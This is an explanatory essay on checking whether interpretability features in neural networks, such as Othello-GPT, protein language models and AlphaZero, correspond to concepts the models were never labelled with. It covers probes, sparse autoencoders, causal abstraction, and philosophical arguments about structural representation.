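# Verifying that interpretability features correspond to concepts the model was never labelled with

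## What is being checked when a feature is matched to a concept?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often isolate a pattern in the numbers a network computes, look at when it appears, and give it a name such as "board square occupied" or "binding site". In many cases the training data contained no labels for these concepts, so the name is the researchers' own interpretation and can be wrong.

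The standard small example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any enemy discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the data marked that C4 lies next to B4. The network's only task was to continue a list with a legal move. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then examined the network's internal numbers and concluded that they encoded the position of the discs.

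### Activations, features and concepts

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. In Othello-GPT, an activation has 512 entries, so it is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A neuron is a single entry in the list.

A concept is a property, object or relation in the world or in the task, whether or not people have a word for it. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit, that some method proposes as meaningful. Researchers have not agreed on definitions of these terms. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) tie a concept to a description in ordinary language, which rules out concepts that nobody can describe. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024)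 define features as the units of a network's representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and they expect some of these to correspond to nothing a person could put into words.

Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlaps cause some interference, which the network can tolerate as long as few concepts are present at once. If this is roughly right, the interpreter has to find the directions before naming them, and two families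 of methods exist for finding them.

### Probes and feature dictionaries

With a probe, the interpreter starts from the concept. He or she collects activations, attaches the right answer to each one, and trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the activation. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $W$ holds one set of weights for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each set of weights is a direction in activation space, so a successful linear probe yields a feature that already has a name.

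Li and colleagues trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while a slightly larger, nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy. The network encoded "mine" and "yours" where the earlier labels had been "black" and "white". A probe tests only for the concept the interpreter chose, and here a small change in that concept turned a poor linear match into a nearly perfect one.

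A feature dictionary works the other way round. The interpreter supplies a large pile of activations and no labels at all, and an algorithm looks for a set of directions from which it can rebuild every activation using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The $d_j$ are the directions, $b$ is a constant offset, and $z_j$ is the strength of direction *j* in this particular activation. For any one input nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. The commonest way to learn a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. An encoder computes the strengths $z$ from $x$, and a decoder uses them to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In one common version, training minimises

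$$\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many directions, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Another version keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Nothing in either recipe mentions meaning. The hope is that directions which rebuild the data economically are also the ones that the network works with, and whether they are depends on conditions that mathematicians can state and that real networks may not meet.

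*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied the method to ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. From activations of 320 numbers, Simon and Zou learned dictionaries of 10,240 directions, or features, each initially identified only by a number. To name a feature, an interpreter looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or has a language model do so. The language model reads strongly and weakly activating examples, describes what the strong ones share, and then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on new examples. Simon and Zou compared their features with Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database of protein annotations, and fewer than 20% matched an annotation. They also had a language model describe a sample of 1,200 features, and the median correlation between its predictions and the real activity was 0.72.

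Naming a feature after finding it can also mislead. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI reported in 2017 and that tracked the positive or negative tone of text reasonably well. They suggest writing its name as sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, because they think OpenAI found a machine concept that overlaps with the human one, and that the plain English word hides the differences.

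### What "never labelled" covers

An unlabelled concept is one for which the model's training supplied no labels, though the interpreter may still have many. In Othello, a few lines of code compute the true board from any list of moves, so Li and colleagues could label as many positions as they liked. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can read many human chess concepts from its activations.

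Sometimes the interpreter has no labels but would recognise the concept on seeing it. One of Simon and Zou's features picks out the hexapeptide beta helix, a way in which a protein chain can coil. Swiss-Prot has no annotation for it, so there was nothing to score the feature against, but a biologist can see what the structures that activate it have in common. Labels can also be incomplete. Another feature marks a short pattern called the Nudix box, which Swiss-Prot records in all but one of the proteins that strongly activate the feature. A second database, InterPro, does list a Nudix motif in that protein, so scoring against Swiss-Prot alone would have counted a correct detection as a mistake.

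Some concepts have no human word. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess program for directions that separate the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects, and kept the directions that carried information missing from human games. In one position, most strong players would press the attack on the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the far side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies. They conveyed the idea by showing example positions to four grandmasters, who afterwards chose AlphaZero's moves more often.

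There is no sharp line between these cases, and where a concept falls depends on who is looking. For example, a structural biologist can immediately name a fold that the programmer who trained the dictionary wouldn't recognize.

The phrase "never labelled" fits large language models even less well. Othello-GPT was trained on moves and ESM-2 on amino acids, so their training data had no words for the concepts that researchers later found in them. A model trained on a large part of the internet has processed the word "sarcasm", definitions of it, and arguments about whether a given remark was sarcastic. Nobody gave the model a table of labelled sentences, but its training text names most of the concepts that researchers would look for, often beside examples. A feature in such a model might respond to sarcasm or to discussion of sarcasm. Finding a sarcasm feature is therefore weaker evidence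 that the model formed the concept unaided than finding a representation of the board in Othello-GPT.

### Three things that "this feature is concept c" can mean

At minimum, matching a feature to the concept *c* means that the feature is strong when *c* is present and weak when it is absent. A probe's accuracy measures this covariation. So does the F1 score that Simon and Zou used, which combines precision (how much of the feature's activity falls on the concept) with recall (how many instances of the concept the feature catches). But covariation is easy to find, and one variable can carry a great deal of information about another without standing in for it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a philosophical paper, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved.

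A stronger claim is that a set of features matches a family of concepts, in which case the features should be related to one another as the concepts are. Mathematically, there should be a structure-preserving map between them. Simon and Zou give a suggestive example involving beta barrels, which are protein sheets rolled into tubes. Three of their features point in similar directions. One responds almost exclusively to the barrels of proteins called TonB-dependent receptors, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to beta barrels more widely and score 0.793 and 0.611 on the receptor barrels. The specific concept lies close to the general one in activation space, which matches how a biologist would classify them. Because the example covers only a few features from one cluster, it illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

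When people say that a feature matches a concept *c*, they usually mean that the model uses the feature as *c* when it computes its output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a version of this claim from the philosopher Harding, who requires that the system use the information an activation carries about a property to perform its task. Harding also requires that the activation could in principle misrepresent the property, but the 2025 paper drops this condition from its own account.

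Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to Othello-GPT's activations for a square that held an opponent's disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. The predictions changed as they would if a real disc were flipped. That matters more than the size of the change, because pushing hard on almost any part of a network will change its output somehow.

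An untrained copy of Othello-GPT shows how a feature can vary with a concept that the network does not use. Someone who guesses "empty" for every square is wrong 47% of the time. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a network with random weights, and these were wrong only 27 to 29% of the time, so the activations carried real information about the board. The untrained network's top move, however, was illegal in 93% of cases. No training had ever shaped it to turn that information into legal play. The information survives because random arithmetic on a list of moves does not erase the list, and the probe, with the interpreter's labels to guide it, learns to dig it out. (Nanda and colleagues report a far lower accuracy for their own probe on a random network, 34 to 37%, so the two papers disagree about how much survives.)

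The answer is rarely so clear for trained networks. Attention weights govern which positions in a protein chain exchange information. In some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest weights link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, cites these figures but cautions that they do not prove that the models rely on structure for their predictions. Simon and Zou intervened on some of their features, but only those for glycine, the simplest amino acid, because it was hard to say what a successful intervention would look like for more complicated concepts. Their binding-site features score well on covariation, but they ran no comparable test of whether the model uses them.

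### Why accuracy is not available, and who needs an answer anyway

An engineer can test a spam filter by running it on a thousand messages that people have already sorted and counting the mistakes. Testing a feature the same way would require a thousand activations for which somebody already knew what the network had encoded, and no such list exists for a network that learned on its own. Swiss-Prot, for example, records facts about proteins but not what ESM-2 does with them. Even perfect labels can therefore show only whether the feature varies with the concept, and without labels, an interpreter can't measure even that.

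Researchers know the true features when they generate the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from features they chose and checked how many of them SAEs recovered. Three of the four SAE designs found between 7 and 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

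On real networks, researchers use substitutes. Klotz and Dantas (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, criticize evaluations of SAEs on vision models for relying mostly on proxy measures or on looking at examples. For language models, the most popular method is to generate a verbal explanation of each feature and score the explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects that the result probably depends on how the experimenter worded the prompts.

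People already need to know whether features match their labels, though there is no good test yet. Suppose an auditor is checking a language model that screens job applications. She can test for bias by race or sex by swapping the names on the forms, because she already suspects it. Peng and colleagues argue that a feature dictionary could also reveal influences that nobody thought to test. But if a feature labelled "gap in employment" actually responds to maternity leave, she will approve a model that she should have rejected. Bereska and Gavves expect the problem to grow, since the features of models that surpass human abilities may fit human intuitions less and less well.

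Biologists have a different reason, which is that finding a functional pattern in proteins by experiment is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* counts only about 350 curated patterns in one of the main databases as of 2025. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose using SAE features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* tries something similar with nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features matched known sources of heat resistance and others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to it, but experts still had to work out by hand what each feature meant.

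A biologist can accept a weaker match than an auditor can. If a feature suggests that a certain amino acid stabilises a nanobody, a laboratory can change that amino acid and measure the melting point, and it hardly matters whether the model used the feature in the way its name implies. An auditor is studying the model itself, so she needs more than a feature that varies with the concept.

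## What would it take for a representation to mirror a concept?

The values of a concept are usually related to one another. One room is next door to another, one number is larger than another, and a black disc on an Othello board turns white when white discs trap it. These relations are the target structure. If a network represents rooms, numbers or discs, its internal states should have matching relations, and an interpreter can look for those as well as for covariation. A structure-preserving map translates internal states into values of the concept and keeps the relations intact.

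### Four rooms on a ring

Suppose a device moves around a ring of four rooms, which in clockwise order are the kitchen, hall, study and bedroom. The kitchen and hall are bright, and the study and bedroom are dark. The device starts in the kitchen, and each command moves it one room clockwise. A model reads the list of commands and has to predict whether the device's light sensor will report bright or dark. Nobody tells the model which room the device is in, or that there are any rooms.

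A model that stored only "bright" could not predict the next reading, because the kitchen leads to another bright room and the hall leads to a dark one. A model needs at least four distinct states to predict well. Suppose an interpreter finds four clusters of activations, $s_1$ to $s_4$, and that successive commands take the model from $s_1$ to $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and back to $s_1$.

Write $f$ for what the command does inside the model, $g$ for what it does to the device, and $\tau$ for the interpreter's translation of states into rooms. The translation preserves structure if, for every state $s$,

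$$\tau(f(s)) = g(\tau(s))$$

On the left, the interpreter applies the command inside the model and then translates. On the right, she translates first and then applies the command to the device. She tries the obvious assignment, with $s_1$ as the kitchen, $s_2$ as the hall, $s_3$ as the study and $s_4$ as the bedroom:

| State | Apply the command, then translate | Translate, then apply the command |
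|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $s_2$, hall | kitchen, hall |
| $s_2$ | $s_3$, study | hall, study |
| $s_3$ | $s_4$, bedroom | study, bedroom |
| $s_4$ | $s_1$, kitchen | bedroom, kitchen |

Both routes end in the same room every time. But if she wrongly assigns $s_3$ to the bedroom and leaves the other labels alone, two of the four checks fail. From $s_2$ the model moves to $s_3$, which she translates as the bedroom, but a device in the hall would move to the study. From $s_3$ the model moves to $s_4$, which she also translates as the bedroom, but a device in the bedroom would move to the kitchen. One wrong label causes two failures because each state is part of two checks, one when the model enters it and one when the model leaves it.

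The map can be many-to-one. A model might have eight clusters and cycle through them in two laps of the ring, perhaps because it also tracks whether the lap is odd or even. The interpreter can then send two clusters to each room, and the equation holds for all eight. Mathematicians call a map that satisfies the equation a homomorphism, or an isomorphism if it also pairs off the two sides exactly. Extra detail in the model does no harm. But if the model lacked detail, with a single state for both the study and the bedroom, no assignment of rooms would work.

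### Similarity, operations and interventions

An interpreter can use a weaker test than this equation and check only whether states that are close together in activation space stand for values that are close together in the world. The three beta-barrel features that Simon and Zou found in a protein model suggest a match of this kind. In the four-room case, suppose the clusters sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. States for neighbouring rooms are then 1 apart, and states for opposite rooms are about 1.41 apart. On the ring, neighbouring rooms are one step apart and opposite rooms are two. The distances differ, but their order is the same, so a comparison by rank would count this as a perfect match.

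Distances don't determine direction, though. Suppose the interpreter swaps two rooms in her translation, so that $s_2$ is the bedroom and $s_4$ is the hall. Neighbouring rooms are still next to each other, and the similarities match exactly as well as before. But the translated device now goes round the ring backwards, and the command equation fails for all four states.

The equation tests whether the operations match, which is therefore a much more demanding requirement. A match can still mislead, because it describes only how states follow one another. A network could track the room perfectly in one part of its activations and compute its predictions from another.

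To rule that out, the interpreter has to intervene on the model. She runs it on two commands, which puts it in $s_3$, and copies that state into a run with no commands, where the device is still in the kitchen. Without the intervention, the model would predict bright now, bright after one command and dark after two. If her map correctly describes how the model uses the state, the model should now predict dark, dark and bright. This is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation with the value that part takes on a different input. Nanda and colleagues used the same logic in their disc-flipping experiment on Othello-GPT, but they added a direction to the activation instead of copying a value from another game.

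### Matching a whole algorithm

An interpreter often has a hypothesis about several internal variables at once and about how the network combines them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition for this case. They treat both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Call the network $\mathcal{L}$, for low-level, and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, for high-level. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

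$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here $\omega(i)$ is the counterpart, $\mathsf{Run}$ works out the values of all the variables after the intervention, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. It is the four-room equation again, with interventions in place of commands. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

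Their worked example is a puzzle that psychologists have set for children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of items, say two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple circuit solves it with three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

$$B_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \quad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \quad C = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

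So $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ does the same for the second pair, and $C$ is the answer.

The network has no gates. It has four inputs, two layers of four units each, and one output. Its units use the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The first layer computes

$$H_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad H_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

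and $H_3$ and $H_4$ do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. The sum $d_1 = H_1 + H_2$ is therefore 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatch, and $d_2 = H_3 + H_4$ works the same way. The rest of the network combines these sums into

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big)$$

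When both pairs match, $y$ is 0. When neither matches, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98, so $y$ is again 0. When only one pair matches, $y$ is 0.01. An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no.

To translate the network into the circuit, Geiger and colleagues set $B_1$ to 1 when $H_1$ equals $H_2$, and $B_2$ to 1 when $H_3$ equals $H_4$. They leave out the second layer of units, which has no counterpart in the circuit.

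An interchange intervention illustrates the condition. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), whose first pair matches and second does not, the network outputs 0.01, which means no. On an input whose first pair is (1, 0), $H_1$ is 1 and $H_2$ is 0. Copying those two values into the original run makes both $d_1$ and $d_2$ equal to 1, so $y$ falls to 0 and the answer becomes yes. The corresponding intervention in the circuit sets $B_1$ to 0, and since $B_2$ is already 0, $C$ becomes 1. The network and the circuit agree, even though the network's actual input still has a matching first pair.

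Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that would fool an interpreter who never intervened. Its variable $D_1$ always records whether the first pair matches, as $B_1$ does. But a second variable, $D_2$, works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output simply copies $D_2$. A probe would read the first pair's status from $D_1$ with perfect accuracy, yet overwriting $D_1$ changes nothing. Under a direct translation of $D_1$ into $B_1$, this circuit fails the exact-transformation condition. (A more contorted translation can make it pass, and if interpreters may use any translation at all, the condition becomes far too easy to meet.)

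For a network this small, one can check every case. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) built a slightly larger version that compares three kinds of shape. It has 81 possible inputs, 6,561 ways to combine an input with a value from another run, and 531,441 ways to bring in values from two other runs. They confirmed in code that the equation held in all of them, as expected, because they had chosen the weights by hand to make it hold.

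When researchers trained a network on the same puzzle, they could not match the circuit's variables to separate groups of neurons. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, which means that each variable lay along directions that combined many neurons. Someone who looked only at individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the algorithm.

### What an error rate means

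*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim for large language models as approximate causal abstraction, in which a simple algorithm must follow the network's causal structure closely enough to explain its behaviour, without having to match it exactly. Researchers usually measure this by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

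To get such a number, someone first has to decide which interventions to try and how often. In the four-room example, if the device also has an anticlockwise command, the map of the interpreter who took $s_3$ for the bedroom fails for four of the eight combinations of state and command. But if the device only moves between the kitchen and the hall in her test data, the map never fails, because the model never visits $s_3$. The map's error rate could be anything from zero to 50% or more, depending on where the device goes.

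The circuit with the idle variable $D_1$ provides a baseline for what a bad map would score. If the inputs are random, replacing the first pair's status with a value from another input should change the answer half the time. In this circuit the answer never changes, so the circuit agrees with the algorithm only in the other half of the tests. A variable with no effect would therefore score 50% accuracy.

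If the score is 95%, the network may be running the proposed algorithm with occasional mistakes, or it may be running a slightly different algorithm perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that the strict definition favours the second description, since some more complicated algorithm will always fit the errors too. They think the simpler algorithm can still be the better explanation, for instance if it predicts more about how the network behaves on new inputs. An interpreter can say that the network misrepresented two different faces as the same only if she prefers the simpler algorithm. Under the more complicated one, the network correctly represented some odd property that those faces share.

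There is no general threshold for a good enough score. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input but only a rougher one for others. For example, the auditor of a hiring model would care more about 20 failures that all involve maternity leave than about 100 failures scattered at random, but an average score doesn't show how failures are distributed.

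### Translating between a model and a person

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if translating its features and then reasoning from them gives the user the same answer as translating the model's output. For example, a model sorts pictures of zeros and ones using two unnamed features. The user translates the features as "is a one" and "is red", and the output as "is even". For a black zero, both features are 0 and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A user who translates the features first gets "not a one, not red" and should also conclude that the number is even. If the two routes agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

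Checking every input is out of the question for anything realistic. A black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten already has 2<sup>100</sup> versions. (The paper compares this unfavourably with the number of atoms in the observable universe, but 2<sup>100</sup> is only about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the usual estimate for the atoms is around 10<sup>80</sup>. It is still far too many to check.)

Agreement about outputs also doesn't rule out bad translations, so Barbiero and colleagues add a condition on the words. They define a concept as a set of objects and a set of descriptions, where the descriptions fit exactly those objects and the objects share exactly those descriptions. A sound translation keeps the objects the same. Translating "red" as the Latin *rubrum* is sound, but translating it as *unum* ("one") isn't, because a red zero is red but not a one. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be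 Defined in Terms of Symmetries* by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), a later version of the proposal, states that a user who can predict a model's outputs may still not understand it.

People rarely have exact boundaries for words like "large", however. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) require only that the model's score change in the same direction as a person's. If enlarging an apple raises a person's score for "size", it must also raise the model's. The amounts can differ, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do when the temperature rises.

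This is easier to test, but the result depends heavily on which changes the interpreter tries. Enlarging a red apple also raises the activity of a feature that counts red pixels. An interpreter would have to enlarge the apple and paint it green to tell that feature from one for size. The formal definition covers this case because it requires agreement for every change that makes things larger in the person's judgment, but an experiment can try only a few of them. The definition also assumes a person who already has the concept, and it is unclear how an interpreter could apply it to a concept that nobody has yet.

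### Does content come from structure?

Philosophers and psychologists have long asked what makes an internal state stand for something. They distinguish the vehicle (the internal state itself) from its content (what the state stands for). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. One family of theories holds that a vehicle gets its content from a structural correspondence with the world.

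The psychologist C. R. Gallistel, writing with Adam King, calls a representation a functioning homomorphism. A desert ant, for example, wanders far from its nest in search of food and then runs almost straight home. If an experimenter moves it from the food to another place, it runs in the direction that would have led home from the food. Each step on the way out must have changed something inside the ant in the same way that it changed the ant's position. This correspondence is the homomorphism, and it is functioning because the ant uses that internal quantity to run home. *Learning and Representation* (Gallistel, 2008) cites this kind of navigation, known as dead reckoning, as part of the behavioural evidence that brains compute representations of the world they experience.

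The philosopher Chris Swoyer emphasized that such a correspondence allows surrogative reasoning, which means working out an answer on the representation and applying it to the thing represented. For example, an interpreter can find out where the device will be after seven commands by stepping the model through seven states and translating the last one as the bedroom, without moving the device.

According to Nicholas Shea, the system itself has to exploit a correspondence; it is not enough that an outsider can use it. For instance, the four clusters in the room-tracking model might form a square while nothing later in the network depends on the distances between them. The square would then help the interpreter draw a floor plan but play no part in the model's predictions. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, attributes a similar condition to defenders of structural representation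 in general, who hold that a structure counts as a representation because it functions as an internal model of something elsewhere. These requirements give interpreters a reason to intervene on the network, since neither distances nor observed sequences of states can show what it exploits.

It is less obvious that each content has its own vehicle. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston doubts the common view that distinct parts of the brain carry distinct contents and that the causal links between those parts implement an algorithm. The rotated network already fits that view poorly, because its variables share the same neurons.

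Other philosophers think that representation doesn't depend on resemblance. A smoke alarm's beep doesn't resemble smoke. It stands for smoke because smoke sets it off and somebody installed the alarm for that purpose. Many features in real networks are more like alarms than maps. A feature for the amino acid glycine is either active or not, so there is hardly any structure to preserve. On a causal account, it stands for glycine because glycine activated it during training, and perhaps also because training kept it for helping to detect glycine.

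Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation don't require resemblance either. In their joint paper, Geiger and colleagues apply them to the XNOR circuit. The variable $B_2$ carries information about whether two faces have the same expression, and the circuit uses it to reach the right answer. If both faces are smiling and somebody sets $B_2$ to 0, it misrepresents them as different. What $B_2$ stands for depends on its causal role, but only once we know that the inputs stand for faces, which we can't learn from the circuit's internal structure.

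The ring of rooms has the same gap. If the interpreter moves every label one room clockwise, so that $s_1$ is the hall and $s_4$ is the kitchen, the command equation still holds for all four states. The light sensor rules this translation out, because the model predicts a bright reading in $s_2$, which the translation labels as the study, and the study is dark. So the structure of the commands can't identify the correct translation without the model's links to the outside world.

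Even those links may not be enough. Suppose a second network learns from the records of a factory that runs four shifts, two in daylight and two at night. If the records use the same arbitrary symbols as the device's log, but the symbol for "clockwise" now means "next shift", the two sets of training data could be identical, and so could the two networks. On a purely structural account, the internal states match the rooms and the shifts equally well. If content depends on causal history, one network represents rooms and the other represents shifts. An interpreter would have to find out where the training data came from to tell which is which, because tests of the finished networks could not distinguish them.

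## Why is finding a structure-preserving map not enough?

Rooms arranged in a ring and shifts in a factory can have the same structure, so a structure-preserving map can't show which of the two a network represents. More basically, an interpreter with enough freedom in choosing the map can find almost any structure almost anywhere.

The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts relate to one another but not what the parts or the relations are like. Newman replied that we can give any collection of things any structure by choosing suitable relations among them, as long as the collection has the right number of members. If we know only that the world has a certain structure, we therefore know only how many things it contains. Russell conceded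 the point in a letter to Newman.

### Twenty-four translations

For example, the model that tracks a device around four rooms has four hidden states, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair them with the rooms. In one wrong pairing, $s_1$ is the kitchen, $s_2$ the study, $s_3$ the hall and $s_4$ the bedroom. A command takes the model from $s_1$ to $s_2$, so on this translation the device jumps from the kitchen to the study, which it can't do. But if the interpreter may decide what counts as the "next" hidden state, she can make the translation work by declaring that $s_3$ follows $s_1$, $s_2$ follows $s_3$, $s_4$ follows $s_2$, and $s_1$ follows $s_4$. The states then translate into kitchen, hall, study, bedroom and kitchen again, in the right order.

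The same recipe rescues any one-to-one translation $\tau$. If $g$ is what the command does to the device, she defines the relation on hidden states as

$$f_\tau(s) = \tau^{-1}(g(\tau(s)))$$

To apply $f_\tau$, she translates the state into a room, moves the device, and translates the new room back into a state. Putting $f_\tau$ into the command equation makes both sides equal to $g(\tau(s))$, so all 24 translations are guaranteed to pass.

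There are six ways to arrange four states in a ring with a direction, and each of them suits four of the 24 translations. The network computes only one of the six. If the interpreter has to use that one, 20 translations fail, and the four that survive are the correct one and its three shifts around the ring, which the light sensor rules out. So Newman's objection works only if someone chooses the relation after choosing the translation. Interpreters have an answer that Russell lacked, because they can look at what the network computes and take the relation from there. (The same applies to similarity. Distances between activations prove nothing if the interpreter picks the measure of distance after seeing the labels.)

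### A rock that tracks rooms

Even when the relation comes from the physical system, a structure-preserving map is not enough, because the interpreter still decides how to group the system's states. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this freedom to argue that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them.

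The atoms of a rock on a windowsill never return to exactly the same arrangement, so at eight successive moments the rock is in eight different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_8$. We can label $r_1$ and $r_5$ "kitchen", $r_2$ and $r_6$ "hall", $r_3$ and $r_7$ "study", and $r_4$ and $r_8$ "bedroom". Under these labels, the rock goes twice around the ring. The transitions are real, since physics did take the rock from $r_1$ to $r_2$, and only the grouping of states into rooms is artificial.

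David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. A device in the kitchen would have gone to the bedroom if it had received an anticlockwise command, but nothing about the rock corresponds to that. To implement an automaton, an object must make the right transition from every state on every input, including the ones that never occur.

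Chalmers noticed that even this is too weak. An object with a clock and a record of its inputs is in a different physical state after every possible history, so someone can label each of those states with whatever state the automaton would have reached. He therefore also required the states to have parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, each value belongs to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must influence one another as the automaton's rules specify.

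Geiger and colleagues build on this reply, and their condition for exact transformations is one way to make it precise. But trained networks spread variables over many neurons, so the researchers let the interpreter redescribe the network's state in new coordinates, for example by a rotation, before looking for the parts.

More inventive redescriptions cause problems. In the circuit with the idle variable, Geiger and colleagues leave $D_1$ (the status of the first pair) alone and replace $D_2$ (the final answer) with $\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$. This always equals the status of the second pair, so the redescribed circuit appears to contain $B_1$ and $B_2$, just as the two-step algorithm does. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 0, however, the interpreter has to hold $D_1$ at 0 and also give $D_2$ a new rule, so that it no longer depends on the first pair and always equals the opposite of the second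 pair's status. The output then matches the algorithm's, but only because she has rebuilt the part of the circuit that produces it.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick works in general. They call the redescription an alignment map, $\phi$. It is a reversible function that turns a layer's activation into a new list of equally many numbers. The interpreter assigns some of those numbers, $u$, to a variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest, $v$, for everything else. For an interchange intervention she runs the network on two inputs, and gets

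$$\phi(h) = (u, v) \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(h') = (u', v')$$

She then lets the first run continue from the activation $\phi^{-1}(u', v)$. In practice, researchers train $\phi$ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's, a method called distributed alignment search. They normally restrict $\phi$ to rotations or similar linear functions, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

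The theorem drops that restriction. It holds that any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- The network is input-injective, which means that two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- The network is output-surjective, which means that for every layer and every possible answer, some activation at that layer leads to that answer without a tie.
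- The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and to leave at least one neuron free in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

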